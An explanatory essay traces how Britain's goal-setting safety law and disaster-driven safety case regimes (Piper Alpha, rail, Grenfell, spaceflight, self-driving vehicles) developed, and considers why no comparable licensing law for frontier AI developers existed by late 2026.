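# Why Britain's safety case tradition produced no frontier AI licensing law

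## What a safety case is and how British regulators use it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In Britain, the operator of an offshore oil platform or a nuclear power station must make such a case to a regulator's satisfaction before the plant may run. Operators of the largest chemical sites must produce a similar document, called a safety report. As of early December 2026, no British law put a comparable duty on developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ministers had promised binding rules for those developers since 2024, and a government body, the AI Security Institute, was studying what a safety case for an AI model might look like. Part of the reason Britain requires safety cases in several industries but not in this one depends on what the older laws demand.

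### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim the case must establish, for instance that a risk is below some threshold. The argument gives the reasons for believing the claim, and the evidence supports those reasons. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds.

For example, a school might want to light a bonfire on its playing field. Its claim is that the fire will not injure any spectator. Its argument is that sparks from a fire of this height travel no more than 20 metres in a light wind, and that no spectator can come closer than 30 metres. Its evidence is the measured distance from the fire to the fence, a rota of stewards, test burns from earlier years and the weather forecast. The scope of the case is this field, a fire of this height and a light wind.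 If the wind strengthens, the case no longer applies, and the school must put the fire out or make a new case.

If the school only listed its precautions (fence, stewards, buckets of sand), a reader would have to guess why they are enough. A written argument lets a sceptic go straight to the weakest point, which in this example is probably the 20 metres. The school also has the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues write that a system is assumed to be unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

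One illustrative safety case for an AI model has the same parts. Its objective is to keep the annual probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. Its scope specifies who can use the model and through what channel, and the case stops applying once the developer has added more than a set amount of further training.

The effectiveness of safety cases is less certain than their wide use suggests. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of their effect, partly because disasters are rare and hard to count. They also report the criticism that a safety case can give false assurance when neither its writer nor its reviewer can properly judge the system. Most practitioners think the method is effective, which is some evidence for it, but they have an interest in the method.

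### Goals in place of rules

British safety law before the 1970s consisted largely of detailed rules for particular workplaces and machines. In 1972 a committee led by Lord Robens reported that there was too much of this law, and that it encouraged people to think of safety as obeying rules somebody else had written. Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The committee's view still underpins the approach of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, according to Brightmine's *R2P2*, a commentary on HSE's methods.

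The 1974 Act requires every employer to protect its workers, and other people whom its work may endanger, "so far as is reasonably practicable". This is goal-setting regulation, in which the law sets the result and leaves the duty holder, the person or company that bears the duty, to find the means. A prescriptive rule might set the height of a guardrail in millimetres, while a goal-setting rule requires the employer to stop people falling, whether by guardrail, by harness or by doing the job from the ground. HSE argues that this approach leaves room for new technology and lets firms meet the goal in the cheapest way that works. Buhl and colleagues make much the same case for AI, where a list of required measures could be out of date within months. The complaint that AI moves too fast for legislation is therefore a stronger objection to prescriptive rules than to the kind of safety law Britain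 already has.

The Act also lets ministers issue detailed rules, called secondary legislation, for particular industries. Barrell (1992), in a paper for a symposium of chemical engineers, described how this worked offshore. A short Act brought existing offshore safety law under the 1974 Act, which gave the government a legal basis to replace the old rules with goal-setting regulations. The offshore safety case rules are regulations of this kind.

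### General duties and permissions

A general duty applies from the first day of work, but nobody has to approve the work beforehand. An inspector may visit a new bakery a month after it opens or five years after. If the owner has neglected the duty, HSE can order changes or prosecute. An AI company with staff in Britain owes the same general duties as any other employer, and it does not need permission under the 1974 Act to train or release a model.

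Under a permissioning regime, as HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* describes it, work can start or continue only when HSE has given its consent, issued a licence or letter of conclusion, or accepted a safety case or safety report. HSE reserves such regimes for activities that involve significant hazard, risk or public concern, such as those that could cause many deaths in one event or a linked series of events, or widespread harm to human health. Buhl and colleagues list help with making biological weapons among the dangers that future AI models may pose. If that danger is real, it fits HSE's description, so the size of the possible harm cannot by itself explain why AI has no such regime.

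The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Secretary of State jointly regulate offshore oil and gas safety cases under the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015. The government's offshore environmental regulator carries out the Secretary of State's share of the work. Running an installation without an accepted safety case is a criminal offence, a rule that HSE traces to the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform disaster. HSE also works with the environmental agencies to assess the safety reports of "upper-tier" chemical sites, which hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances.

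The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites and attaches binding conditions to each licence, among them a duty to produce safety cases.

Railway companies wrote safety cases until 2006, when new regulations replaced these with a safety certificate for train operators and a safety authorisation for the companies that manage the track and stations. Responsibility for rail safety moved that year from HSE to the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which is also the railway's economic regulator. Permissioning continues, because a train operator on the main line still needs ORR's certificate before it can run a service. In 2024 ORR began to review how railway companies weigh the costs and benefits of safety measures, and whether they systematically test what is reasonably practicable.

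### How safe is safe enough

In all these industries, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The meaning of this standard comes from a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may decline a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

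ALARP is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, which rejects any measure that costs more than it is worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the duty holder must adopt even such a measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million is plainly disproportionate to spare five workers bruised knees but plainly justified to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

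Inspectors make most decisions without calculating costs and benefits. They compare what the company does with recognised good practice in the industry, and a match is usually enough. If a new technology has no established good practice of its own, HSE expects the duty holder to follow whatever practice does apply and then work out from first principles what more it could do, with a formal cost-benefit analysis if the matter is complex or the stakes are high.

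Numerical limits frame the judgement. They go back to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, and the document that HSE (1992) revised four years after its first publication was the result. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme beyond nuclear power. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of onshore pipeline operators, sets out the limits, all of them for one person's risk of death in a year:

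| Limit | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Above this, unacceptable except for exceptional reasons | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Below this, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A risk between the two limits is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE (2025) was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but said it did not intend to change the principles behind the tolerability framework.

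For example, suppose 50 workers at a plant each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death every year. That risk falls between the limits, so the employer has to look for ways to reduce it. One measure would halve the risk for 20 years.

- The measure cuts each worker's yearly risk by 1 in 20,000.
- Over 50 workers and 20 years, that averts 50 × 20 ÷ 20,000 = 0.05 expected deaths.
- At £2 million for each death averted, the benefit is £100,000.
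- With a disproportion factor of 3, the employer must be ready to spend up to £300,000.

So the employer would have to adopt the measure if it cost £250,000, two and a half times the benefit, but would have good grounds to refuse if it cost £600,000.

The £2 million is a round number, a little below current official figures. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's manual for appraising public spending, refers officials to a Department for Transport data book for the latest value. It stresses that this is the value of a small change in the risk of death, not the price of a life. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives £2,411,659 for each road death in Great Britain (the column heading dates the prices to 2023). That value raises the employer's ceiling to about £362,000. UKOPA reaches roughly £2.5 million by adjusting HSE's 2001 figure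 for inflation, while HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* still gives £1,336,800, a value from 2003.

The disproportion factor is even less fixed, and HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors started from the factors HSE proposed to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 to members that have not set their own values. In the example, that would raise the ceiling to £1 million on the £2 million valuation.

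The estimate of how likely the accident is matters more than any of these choices. In its checklist, HSE gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year over a life of 25 years. Eliminating that risk is worth £9,283 by this method, or about £93,000 after multiplying by 10, which is very little for a disaster of that size. If the likelihood were 1 in 1,000 a year, the second figure would be about £9.3 million. HSE therefore asks duty holders to test how much the answer changes when the inputs change. It also does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole of an ALARP argument, or as justification for a risk above the upper limit. Even so, the method works best where engineers have failure rates to put into it, and it is not obvious what an AI developer would use instead.

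### What would count as a frontier AI licensing law

A frontier AI licensing law would be a statute that forbids training or releasing a frontier model until a regulator has approved the model or its developer. A statute is a licensing law if a developer breaks the law by going ahead while the regulator remains unconvinced.

Several weaker kinds of rule fail that test. A reporting duty would make developers tell the government about large training runs or serious incidents. A duty to give testing access would let government experts examine a model before release. Either might give officials good reason for alarm, but they could not stop the release without some further power.

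A duty to publish a safety policy is also weaker than a duty to produce a safety case. These policies, often called safety frameworks, describe how a company plans to assess and limit the risks of all its frontier models. Buhl and colleagues counted 16 companies that had promised to publish one before an international AI summit in 2025, four of which had done so by the time of writing. A safety case concerns a single system, and it must also justify the framework by explaining why a model that stays within the company's own thresholds is safe enough to release. A law that only required companies to publish their frameworks could still leave every release decision to them.

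British law can also require either a written safety argument or permission without requiring the other. Operators of major pipelines must prepare a document demonstrating that they have identified the major accident hazards and evaluated the risks, but they do not have to wait for HSE to accept it. Asbestos removal contractors need a licence but write no safety case. Offshore law requires both the written argument and the permission. Parliament could therefore require AI developers to write safety cases without creating a licensing law, or license them without requiring safety cases. Buhl and colleagues advise governments to consider safety cases as a way of checking compliance with future regulation, which leaves open whether developers would need a licence. The binding rules that ministers promised in 2024 did not have to include licensing either, because a duty to report or to allow testing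 would also have been binding.

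## How disasters led to Britain's safety case laws

Barrell, then head of HSE's offshore division, wrote in 1992 that it often takes a major accident to make industry, government and legislators reexamine existing rules. His division existed because of the 1988 fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 men. Accidents also preceded the laws for nuclear sites, chemical plants and railways, although they explain some of those laws much better than others.

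### Nuclear licensing after Windscale

In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, where the state-owned Atomic Energy Authority made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Nobody died in the fire, but radioactive iodine drifted over nearby farms, and officials had the milk from about 500 square kilometres poured away. Later estimates of cancer deaths over the following decades range from a few dozen to a hundred or more. Sir William Penney, who had led the British atomic bomb project, held a private inquiry and finished it within the month. The government published a shortened account and kept the full report secret for thirty years.

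Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act in 1959, less than two years after the Windscale fire, and consolidated the law in the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Companies needed a licence to install or operate a reactor. Both Acts exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, whose reactor had caught fire.

That exemption makes more sense if the Act was written for an industry that was about to grow than if it was simply a response to Windscale. Builders were already working on the first commercial nuclear power stations, and somebody had to settle who would pay if one damaged its neighbours, which is why the Act's title mentions insurance. The fire probably sped up the law and made outside inspection harder to refuse, but Britain would have needed some law on civil reactors in those years anyway.

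The nuclear industry has used safety cases for longer than other industries have, according to *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a history by an official in Australia's offshore safety administration. Britain was therefore using the method well before the accidents that led other industries to adopt it.

### Flixborough and Seveso

The chemical industry took far longer. In June 1974 a badly designed modification failed at a plant at Flixborough in Lincolnshire. Several tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped and exploded, killing 28 workers. Wilkinson counts another 36 people injured on the site and 53 casualties outside it.

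The new HSE set up a panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. In 1976 the committee proposed requiring companies with dangerous plants to notify the authorities, assess and control what could go wrong, and prepare in case the controls failed. Preparation included emergency plans, warnings to the public and planning rules that kept houses away from the plants.

The committee, which was the first expert body to work out a safety case rule for British industry outside the nuclear sector, also considered licensing and decided against it. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, recalled its reasons in his lecture *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996). The members thought that a strongly interventionist licensing scheme tended to shift responsibility from the operator to the regulator and discouraged innovation. In 1979 they recommended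 what they called "supervised self-regulation" instead.

HSE had meant to back this strategy with regulations, but Europe legislated first. In 1976 a chemical plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin, a highly toxic substance, and the European Community responded with a directive in 1982. According to Wilkinson, British ideas significantly influenced the directive. Britain put it into law through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 (CIMAH), ten years after Flixborough.

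Under CIMAH a manufacturer had to send HSE a written report on its dangerous substances, the accidents they might cause and its precautions. HSE could only ask for improvements until it was satisfied with the information, and did not formally approve or accept the report.

Europe's influence on these regulations is hard to measure. Britain had planned them before the directive, so some version of CIMAH would probably have arrived without it. But the directive obliged ministers to carry out a plan they could otherwise have dropped. Through the directive, accidents abroad also came to shape British law. Wilkinson links later amendments of CIMAH to the gas leak at Bhopal in India and to a warehouse fire in Switzerland.

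### Offshore law before Piper Alpha

The offshore industry already had a safety law prompted by a disaster. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) traces that law back to the early 1960s, when ministers learned that there might be gas under the North Sea and wanted it quickly. They reused licence terms that officials had written in 1935 for drilling on land. Licensed companies had to obey the minister's safety instructions, and the minister told the industry to follow the Institute of Petroleum's code of practice, which had no legal force.

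In December 1965 BP's drilling rig Sea Gem sank, and 13 men died. The inquiry reported in 1967 that the only penalty for neglecting safety procedures was to revoke the licence, which was too drastic to be of much use against ordinary failings. Licensing had done very little for safety, because nobody had to show anything about safety to get or keep a licence to drill.

The Sea Gem inquiry asked for a code with the force of law. The Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971 let ministers write one, with the detail in secondary legislation so that they could update it as the technology changed. Officials took until 1980 to finish the eleven sets of regulations. The first substantive health and safety regulations appeared in 1976, more than a decade after the Sea Gem sank. Rules on well control came last, when several of the largest fields were already in production.

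Meanwhile, after the Robens committee reported, safety law on land had moved from detailed rules to goals. In 1977 ministers added parts of the Health and Safety at Work Act to the 1971 offshore regime without rethinking the offshore rules, and left the Department of Energy's Petroleum Engineering Division to enforce both. That division had also taken over licensing exploration and production. Paterson calls the arrangement untidy at best and incoherent at worst.

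Britain had one chance to change this arrangement before Piper Alpha. In 1977 oil blew out of a well on the Ekofisk Bravo platform in Norwegian waters, and the British government asked a committee under Dr J. H. Burgoyne to review offshore safety. The committee saw the problems of running two systems together, but in 1980 its majority advised leaving safety with the Department of Energy. Two members dissented and warned of the "possibility of shared values and membership of closed groups" between the regulator and the industry.

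### The fire of 6 July 1988

Piper Alpha stood about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen and produced roughly a tenth of Britain's North Sea oil. Occidental Petroleum operated it, and 226 people were on board.

Two pumps, A and B, moved condensate, a light and very flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. On the morning of 6 July the crew took pump A out of service for an overhaul. Workers also removed its pressure safety valve for testing and covered the open end of the pipe with a blind flange (a metal disc). The flange was not tight enough to hold pressure.

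The platform relied on a permit-to-work system, in which each maintenance job had a signed form that the crew were supposed to check before they restarted any equipment. Pump A had two forms that day, one for the overhaul and one for the missing valve. The crew filed forms by location, and since the valve was some distance from the pump, the two forms went into different boxes. The engineer who filled in the valve's form did not speak to the man in charge of the night shift, who was busy.

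At about 9:45 p.m., pump B stopped and would not restart. The night shift looked through the forms and found the one for pump A's overhaul, but not the other one. Because the overhaul had hardly begun, they concluded that pump A was safe to use. When they started pump A, condensate escaped through the loose flange and exploded. The inquiry thought that as little as 30 kilograms had leaked, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*.

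A leak of that size need not have destroyed a platform. But the walls around the pumps could withstand a fire but not an explosion, and the blast wrecked the control room next door. The crew had switched the diesel fire pumps to manual control to protect divers in the water, and nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Claymore and Tartan, two neighbouring platforms that shared pipelines with Piper Alpha, kept producing. About twenty minutes after the explosion, the heat burst the gas pipeline from Tartan, and after that nobody could have saved Piper Alpha.

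Many of the crew had gathered in the accommodation block. Smoke kept helicopters from landing, and the platform's manager gave no order to leave. The 61 survivors escaped by jumping into the sea or climbing down to it. The disaster killed 165 people on board and two men in a rescue boat.

A report that Occidental commissioned in 1986 had warned that a fire fed by the gas pipelines would be almost impossible to fight. In 1987 a worker died after the same permit system broke down, and a court fined the company.

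### Lord Cullen's inquiry and the 1992 regulations

The government set up a public inquiry under Lord Cullen a week after the fire. It sat for 180 days, and ministers published his report on 12 November 1990.

Cullen put the main blame on Occidental, whose managers were too easily satisfied that all was well. He also harshly criticised the regulator, the Department of Energy. Its inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, but he called their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety. They examined equipment but paid little attention to how the company managed it.

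As Paterson reads the report, the rules were part of the problem. Offshore companies attended to the rules instead of the dangers of their own platforms, the same effect Robens had complained of on land. The rules also dealt poorly with dangers that came from several things going wrong together. On Piper Alpha these were a missing valve, a form in the wrong box, a wall built only to withstand fire and a neighbouring platform's pipeline. Separate requirements for each item could easily have missed the combination.

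Politicians argued over whether the department had simply been short of staff. In the debate recorded in Hansard (1990), the official report of Parliament, Labour's Frank Dobson said the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations when the fire broke out. John Wakeham, the Energy Secretary, did not dispute this, but replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, a figure that must have included more than field staff. He added that the department had trouble recruiting because the industry paid more.

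The department had an obvious conflict of interest because it both licensed oil production and policed its safety, as Paterson and others point out. But according to Wakeham, this was not why Cullen wanted safety moved elsewhere. He told MPs that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production before safety. Wakeham was defending his own officials, but MPs could check his account against the report the same day.

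Cullen made 106 recommendations. The central ones were:

- Each operator should submit a safety case for each installation, and a new installation should not start work until the regulator had accepted it.
- The case should show that the company's safety management was adequate, that it had identified and controlled the major hazards, and that the crew would have a temporary refuge and a way off in an emergency.
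- Operators should audit their own safety management, and the regulator should check the audits.
- Goals should replace most of the detailed regulations.
- One body, a division of HSE with specialist inspectors, should regulate offshore safety.

The government accepted all 106 recommendations on the day of publication. HSE took over offshore safety in April 1991, at first acting for the Employment Department under an agreement. The Offshore Safety Act of March 1992 gave HSE its own enforcement powers and brought the old offshore laws under the 1974 Act. A second Act that month protected offshore safety representatives from dismissal for doing their job. Ministers made the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations in November 1992, two years after the report and a little over four years after the fire. HSE dates their effect from 31 May 1993, with some transitional arrangements.

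Unlike CIMAH, they barred operators from running an installation until HSE had accepted its safety case, and made it an offence not to follow the procedures in the accepted case. Cullen later described this as self-regulation "fenced with criminal sanctions".

The industry largely went along with this. *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990) reports that operators hoped responsibility for safety would pass promptly to HSE. They had reason to be content, since Cullen drew on the best existing practice among oil companies and agreed with the head of Conoco's British business that nobody could create safety by legislation. Wilkinson reports that one company, without waiting for the regulations, built a separate platform for its crew's living quarters and joined it to the main complex by a 70-metre bridge, long enough to keep the quarters clear of a burst gas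 pipe.

HSE received more than 100 responses to its draft, some of which objected to the details. Some companies thought the draft relied too heavily on numerical risk estimates, or that its rules for refuges suited only large platforms. Some also complained that formal acceptance went beyond the rules on land. Barrell answered that it would make no sense to demand a demonstration of safety and then decline to judge it, and that people working in such isolated places needed the extra assurance.

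The regulator also had to be able to judge the safety cases it was asked to accept. The government planned to raise the budget for offshore safety from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. HSE's offshore division began with about 100 staff, had 226 a year later and aimed for 400 by April 1994. It could fill many of these posts with people who already knew oil platforms or had assessed safety reports from chemical plants.

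### The railways

Five months after Piper Alpha, on 12 December 1988, a commuter train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in south London, and a third train hit the wreckage. The collision killed 35 people. A loose wire, left behind during rewiring work, had stopped a signal from turning red. Anthony Hidden, the barrister who led the public inquiry, reported in 1989 on poor testing and excessive working hours at British Rail, the state company that ran both the track and the trains. The railway changed its working practices as a result, but the inquiry did not lead directly to a safety case law.

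Privatisation did far more to bring safety cases to the railways. The government wanted to break up British Rail so that one company, Railtrack, owned the track and many others ran the trains. Ministers saw a danger of confusion between these future companies and asked the Health and Safety Commission, HSE's parent body, how to keep such a railway safe. Early in 1993 the Commission proposed safety cases. The Railways Act 1993 brought rail safety under the 1974 Act, and the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 took effect that February, a few weeks before Railtrack took over. HSE judged Railtrack's safety case, and Railtrack judged those of the train companies.

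On 5 October 1999 a local train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, outside Paddington station, and collided head-on with an express, killing 31 people. Both train companies and Railtrack were operating under accepted safety cases. Ministers kept the safety case system, but new regulations in 2000 moved the job of judging the train companies' cases from Railtrack to HSE. Lord Cullen also led the inquiry into this crash, but he did not report until 2001, after the change.

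### From disaster to statute

| Event | Deaths | Law that followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, 1957 | None at the time | Nuclear licensing Act, 1959 | Under 2 years |
| Sea Gem, 1965 | 13 | Offshore Act, 1971, with detailed rules | Over 5 years for the Act, about 15 for all the rules |
| Flixborough, 1974 | 28 | CIMAH, 1984 | 10 years |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | 167 | Offshore safety case regulations, 1992 | 4 years |
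| Clapham, 1988 | 35 | Railway safety case regulations, 1994 | 5 years, mainly for privatisation |
| Ladbroke Grove, 1999 | 31 | Revised railway regulations, 2000 | 1 year |

The Piper Alpha disaster led to a law in four steps. People in Britain saw a disaster kill their own countrymen. A public inquiry blamed the system of regulation as well as the company. Parliament extended an existing Act, which let ministers make new rules by regulation. The industry accepted those rules with little resistance.

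None of the other cases fits this pattern completely. Windscale killed nobody at the time, and Penney did not hold a public inquiry. Seveso had no British victims, and it mattered in Britain only because a European directive bound the government. An existing Act helped a great deal in 1984 and 1992, but Parliament legislated without one in 1959, and again after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. The resulting 1995 Act provided for licensing companies that run adventure activities for young people, although there had been no public inquiry on anything like the scale of Cullen's.

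Consent from the industry is harder to test, because a list of safety laws leaves out the cases in which companies resisted and won. Even offshore, a disaster had already discredited the old arrangements by the time the companies cooperated in 1990. In The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, a Glasgow professor wrote that the oil majors had run the industry virtually on their own terms until Cullen's report.

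A disaster alone does not produce a safety case law. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 and 193 people died, more than on Piper Alpha. Britain made its ferry rules stricter but did not adopt a safety case law for ships. After the Ekofisk blowout, a committee recommended leaving responsibility for offshore safety where it was. An earlier death on Piper Alpha, under the platform's permit system, led only to a fine.

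A disaster is not strictly necessary for new safety rules, either. Privatisation would have required the 1994 railway regulations even if no train had crashed at Clapham. Asbestos removal has required a licence since 1983, although asbestos kills people over decades and no single accident prompted the rule. The 1974 Act, under which ministers made most of these regulations, came from a planned review of safety law rather than a disaster, as Wilkinson points out.

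Still, laws that didn't follow a disaster in their own industry often borrowed from one that had followed a disaster elsewhere. The railway regulations came little more than a year after the offshore ones, and Cullen noted how similar some of their provisions were. If Piper Alpha had not burned, ministers might have chosen another way to manage safety across a divided railway. Historians cited in the University of Reading's *Conference presentations next week* also doubt that any single accident led to the laws. They argue that a run of disasters between 1987 and 1989 coincided with political disputes over regulation and growing concern about nuclear and other hazardous sites, and that together these gave public opinion much more weight.

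The Sea Gem and Piper Alpha make the best comparison because both were offshore disasters under British law. After the Sea Gem, Parliament provided for detailed rules because most safety law then took that form. After Piper Alpha in 1988, ministers already had an Act built around goals, a kind of safety report that chemical companies had been writing since 1984, and a regulator that knew how to read such reports. Piper Alpha's far higher death toll may explain why ministers acted faster, but it cannot explain why they chose a safety case.

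## Safety case laws for tall buildings, spaceflight and self-driving vehicles

Britain kept creating permissioning regimes after the railways. Between 2018 and 2024 Parliament passed Acts on rocket launches, tall blocks of flats and self-driving vehicles, each requiring someone to satisfy a public authority about safety. Only the Act on tall buildings followed a British disaster. The Act on vehicles passed in 2024, the year ministers first promised binding rules for frontier AI, so Parliament was still willing to require advance approval for new technology.

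### Grenfell and the Building Safety Act

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding and insulation, killing 72 people. The government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer and former chair of HSE, to review the rules. Her report, *Building a Safer Future* (Hackitt, 2018), described an industry that tried to build as quickly and cheaply as possible and used ambiguous guidance to get around the rules. Fire risk assessments were often a box-ticking exercise, and the law made no single person responsible for the safety of a whole building.

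Hackitt modelled her proposal on the safety case regimes of the offshore and chemical industries. The owner of a tower would present a safety case, usually every five years, to a joint body of existing regulators, showing that the risks were as low as reasonably practicable. She observed that Britain had adopted most of its safety case regimes in reaction to a major event, as it was now doing again.

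Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022 with support from all parties, according to a Lords debate in Hansard, *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026). The Act set up a Building Safety Regulator, at first inside HSE, instead of the joint body Hackitt had proposed. The government's guidance, *Preparing a safety case report*, applies to buildings in England with at least two homes that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high.

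Under the *Building Safety Act 2022*, every occupied tower has at least one "accountable person", typically the owner or whoever must repair the shared parts. This person must assess the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure, and take "all reasonable steps" to control them. The principal accountable person then writes a safety case report, including details of the building's structure, fire doors, escape routes and emergency plan. If an old tower's records are missing, the report must explain how the writer tried to find them.

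This duty is weaker than the offshore one, because it begins only once people live in the tower and does not require the regulator to accept the report first. The principal accountable person must tell the regulator that the report exists and hand it over on request. The regulator can also order that person to apply for a certificate, and must refuse it if the building's managers are neglecting their duties. But the Act's rules on certificates don't force the tower to be emptied after a refusal, because they don't make it an offence to keep the building occupied.

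The power to refuse permission in advance comes from a separate set of approvals called gateways, which apply at the planning stage (gateway 1), before construction (gateway 2) and before anyone moves in (gateway 3). At gateway 2, the regulator checks the design against the building regulations and the competence of the project team, as BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026) explains. At gateway 3, the developer must show that the finished work complies. If residents move into a new tower without a completion certificate, the accountable person can go to prison for up to two years. Parliament therefore required both a written safety argument and prior permission, but it did not make the permission depend on the argument.

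### Delays at the gateways

The regulator is supposed to decide within 12 weeks on a new building and within 8 weeks on work to an existing one. In August 2025 the median decision time for new buildings was 43 weeks, and the regulator approved only 39% of applications (Housing Today, 2026). Hackitt had told peers in July that about 30,000 homes were stuck at gateway 2 (Propertymark, *Building Safety Regulator told to tackle delays*, 2025). In December a Lords committee called the waiting times "unacceptable" (Tuahene, *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords*, 2025).

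Some of the delayed work would have made buildings safer. Owners needed approval to replace dangerous cladding, and in November 2025 decisions on such repairs took 44 weeks, during which residents went on living in the affected buildings.

Performance improved a good deal over the following year. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives these figures for the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026:

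| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Median time | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New towers and conversions | 42 | 95% | 20 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Repairs such as new cladding | 122 | 93% | 32 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Work inside existing towers | 218 | 91% | 30 weeks | 8 weeks |

Three years after the gateways opened, no new tower approved at gateway 2 had reached final assessment at gateway 3, partly because towers take years to build. But *Gateway 3 delays leave thousands of new homes empty*, by the law firm Kennedys, cites reports of nearly 5,600 homes unoccupied because of delays at gateway 3.

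The Lords heard several explanations in June 2026. The regulator had at first borrowed specialists from other bodies to form a team for each application, and Britain had too few building and fire inspectors. Developers complained that nobody had told them what a good application looked like. The regulator replied that some developers could not show how their buildings would avoid collapse, and that applicants had submitted computer models that showed smoke being pumped into the fire exits. By then the government had changed the regulator's leadership, paid for more staff and moved it out of HSE.

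Opponents of a licence for AI models can point to these delays, which are good evidence that a permissioning regime does harm if the regulator cannot staff it. The delays are much weaker evidence against safety cases, because the queues formed at the gateways and not over the safety case reports. They also came too late to explain the government's first decisions on AI, since the gateways only opened in October 2023.

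### Launching rockets from Britain

Parliament passed the Space Industry Act 2018 because the government wanted a launch industry. No disaster like the Grenfell fire had prompted it, since nobody had yet launched a satellite from British soil. In *CAA becomes UK space regulator and launches licencing regime*, the aerospace trade body ADS welcomed a regime that would protect the public while allowing the sector to grow.

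Ministers filled in the detail with the *Space Industry Regulations 2021*, which made the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) the regulator. Anyone who wants to launch a craft from Britain to above the stratosphere needs its licence. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance for launch and return operator licence applicants and licensees* (2024) tells applicants to build a safety case in roughly this order:

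1. Analyse the dangers of the flight and of the work on the ground.
2. Describe the rocket, its propellants, the launch site, and the places and people under its path.
3. Identify every potential major accident, and estimate how likely and how severe it would be.
4. Match each risk to the measures that will control it, and explain how each measure works.
5. Show that the risks are then as low as reasonably practicable, and that what remains is acceptable.

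For example, a company planning to fly over a fishing ground would have to estimate the chance that debris hits a boat, then consider whether to change the route, launch at another time or fit a system that ends the flight early. The test for rejecting one of these measures is the same as the test for rejecting a safety measure on an oil platform.

The guidance borrows openly from other safety case regimes. Under it, applicants should concentrate on unlikely but severe events and can choose their own methods. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) can send a safety case back repeatedly until it is compelling. One case can cover several rockets and flight paths. If the company doesn't yet know the details of every mission, the CAA can ask for more information before each launch. Once licensed, the company must keep to its safety case and revise it, according to the CAA's *Safety requirements*.

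In January 2023, the American company Virgin Orbit made the first attempt to reach orbit from Britain, using a rocket launched from an airliner that had taken off from Cornwall. The rocket failed, and nobody was hurt. The safety case rules were already in force, so Parliament had legislated before the first accident.

### Authorising a car to drive itself

British road law assumes that a car has a human driver. Carmakers may sell limited self-driving features, but a driver must remain in control (Moran, 2025, *Driverless cars arrival on UK roads delayed until 2027*). A company that wants to run driverless taxis needs the law to change.

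Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Transport Secretary can authorise a vehicle that can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) explains that "safely" means to an acceptable standard and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The authorisation must state whether each self-driving feature needs a person in the vehicle who can take over. Ministers can also attach conditions.

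The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to set out the safety standard in a statement of safety principles. They must consult manufacturers, road users and road safety groups, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement. The principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

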